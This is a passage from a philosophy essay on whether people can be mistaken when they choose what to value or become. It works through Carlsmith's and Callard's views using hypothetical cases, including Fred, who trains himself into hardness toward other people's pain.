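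Carlsmith also says he hasn't worked out how a choice can follow no standard without being arbitrary. He thinks such a choice must differ from picking one of two identical things, because it doesn't leave the person indifferent between the options. That difference is real, but the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people also become attached to what they happened to pick. So Fatima's attachment to the life she chose wouldn't show that she had chosen it for a reason.

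### Whether she can still be mistaken

Someone who hesitates over what to become usually thinks she could choose wrongly. A wrong choice may seem impossible, though, if people make their deep wants by choosing.

The view leaves room for some mistakes, such as Ines's wrong forecast that company would cure her loneliness. Fatima can commit to being a loyal daughter and then lie to her father. If she does, she has failed to become what she chose to be, but she hasn't chosen wrongly.

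Carlsmith also says it would be a mistake for him to put his resources into eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves favors it. This fits awkwardly with his claim that even a unanimous set of idealized selves wouldn't bind him. If he is free to reject their verdict, it is unclear why that verdict would make eating bricks a mistake. His best answer is probably that eating bricks would go against what he cares about now, and that his idealized selves' agreement is evidence of how firmly he cares about it. But on that answer, his present self again decides what counts as a mistake.

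Aspirants can be mistaken too. Callard says they give up things they know to be good for something that may not be good. The man at the symphony could listen for years and conclude that he got nothing from it. If an aspirant succeeds, it is harder to say what mistake he has made.

Suppose Fred hopes to become hard because he has an inkling that there is something fine about not minding other people's pain. He finds teachers, practices on small occasions, and is ashamed when he flinches. Ten years later he feels only contempt for his old scruples. He says he wanted to be like this all along, but his sister thinks he has ruined himself.

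If the later self sets the standard, Fred has succeeded, and his sister is wrong. Callard could reply that aspiration is a way of learning to appreciate something valuable, and that contempt has nothing valuable in it for Fred to appreciate. But then the value sets the standard, and the later self can be wrong about it. Callard considers the suggestion that values, rather than future selves, guide aspirants, and answers that it doesn't matter much which way we put it. It seems to matter for Fred, because if the value is the guide, he can be mistaken even though he is completely satisfied.

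Carlsmith can't give this answer, because he is working with a view on which no values are independent of people's attitudes. He can say that the hard Fred is a mistake by the standards of the Fred who loved his sister and a success by the standards of the Fred who no longer does, but he has no further standard for deciding between these verdicts, so one simply has to pick. This is easy to accept in Ines's case, because few people think it would be a mistake for her to prefer either the coast or a house full of friends. It is a serious problem in Fred's case, because anyone who thinks that he has gone wrong, and not just that he has disappointed his sister and his earlier self, needs a standard that doesn't come from him.

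Even without such a standard, Fred could have made it easier to notice that he was going wrong. The man at the symphony can still be bored after a year of concerts and stop going, but Fred's training removes the feelings that might have made him stop. He also chose teachers who already admired hardness, so nobody he listened to was likely to object. Before he began, he could have asked his sister to tell him each year what she thought he was losing, and promised himself to stop for a while if he found he no longer cared what she said.
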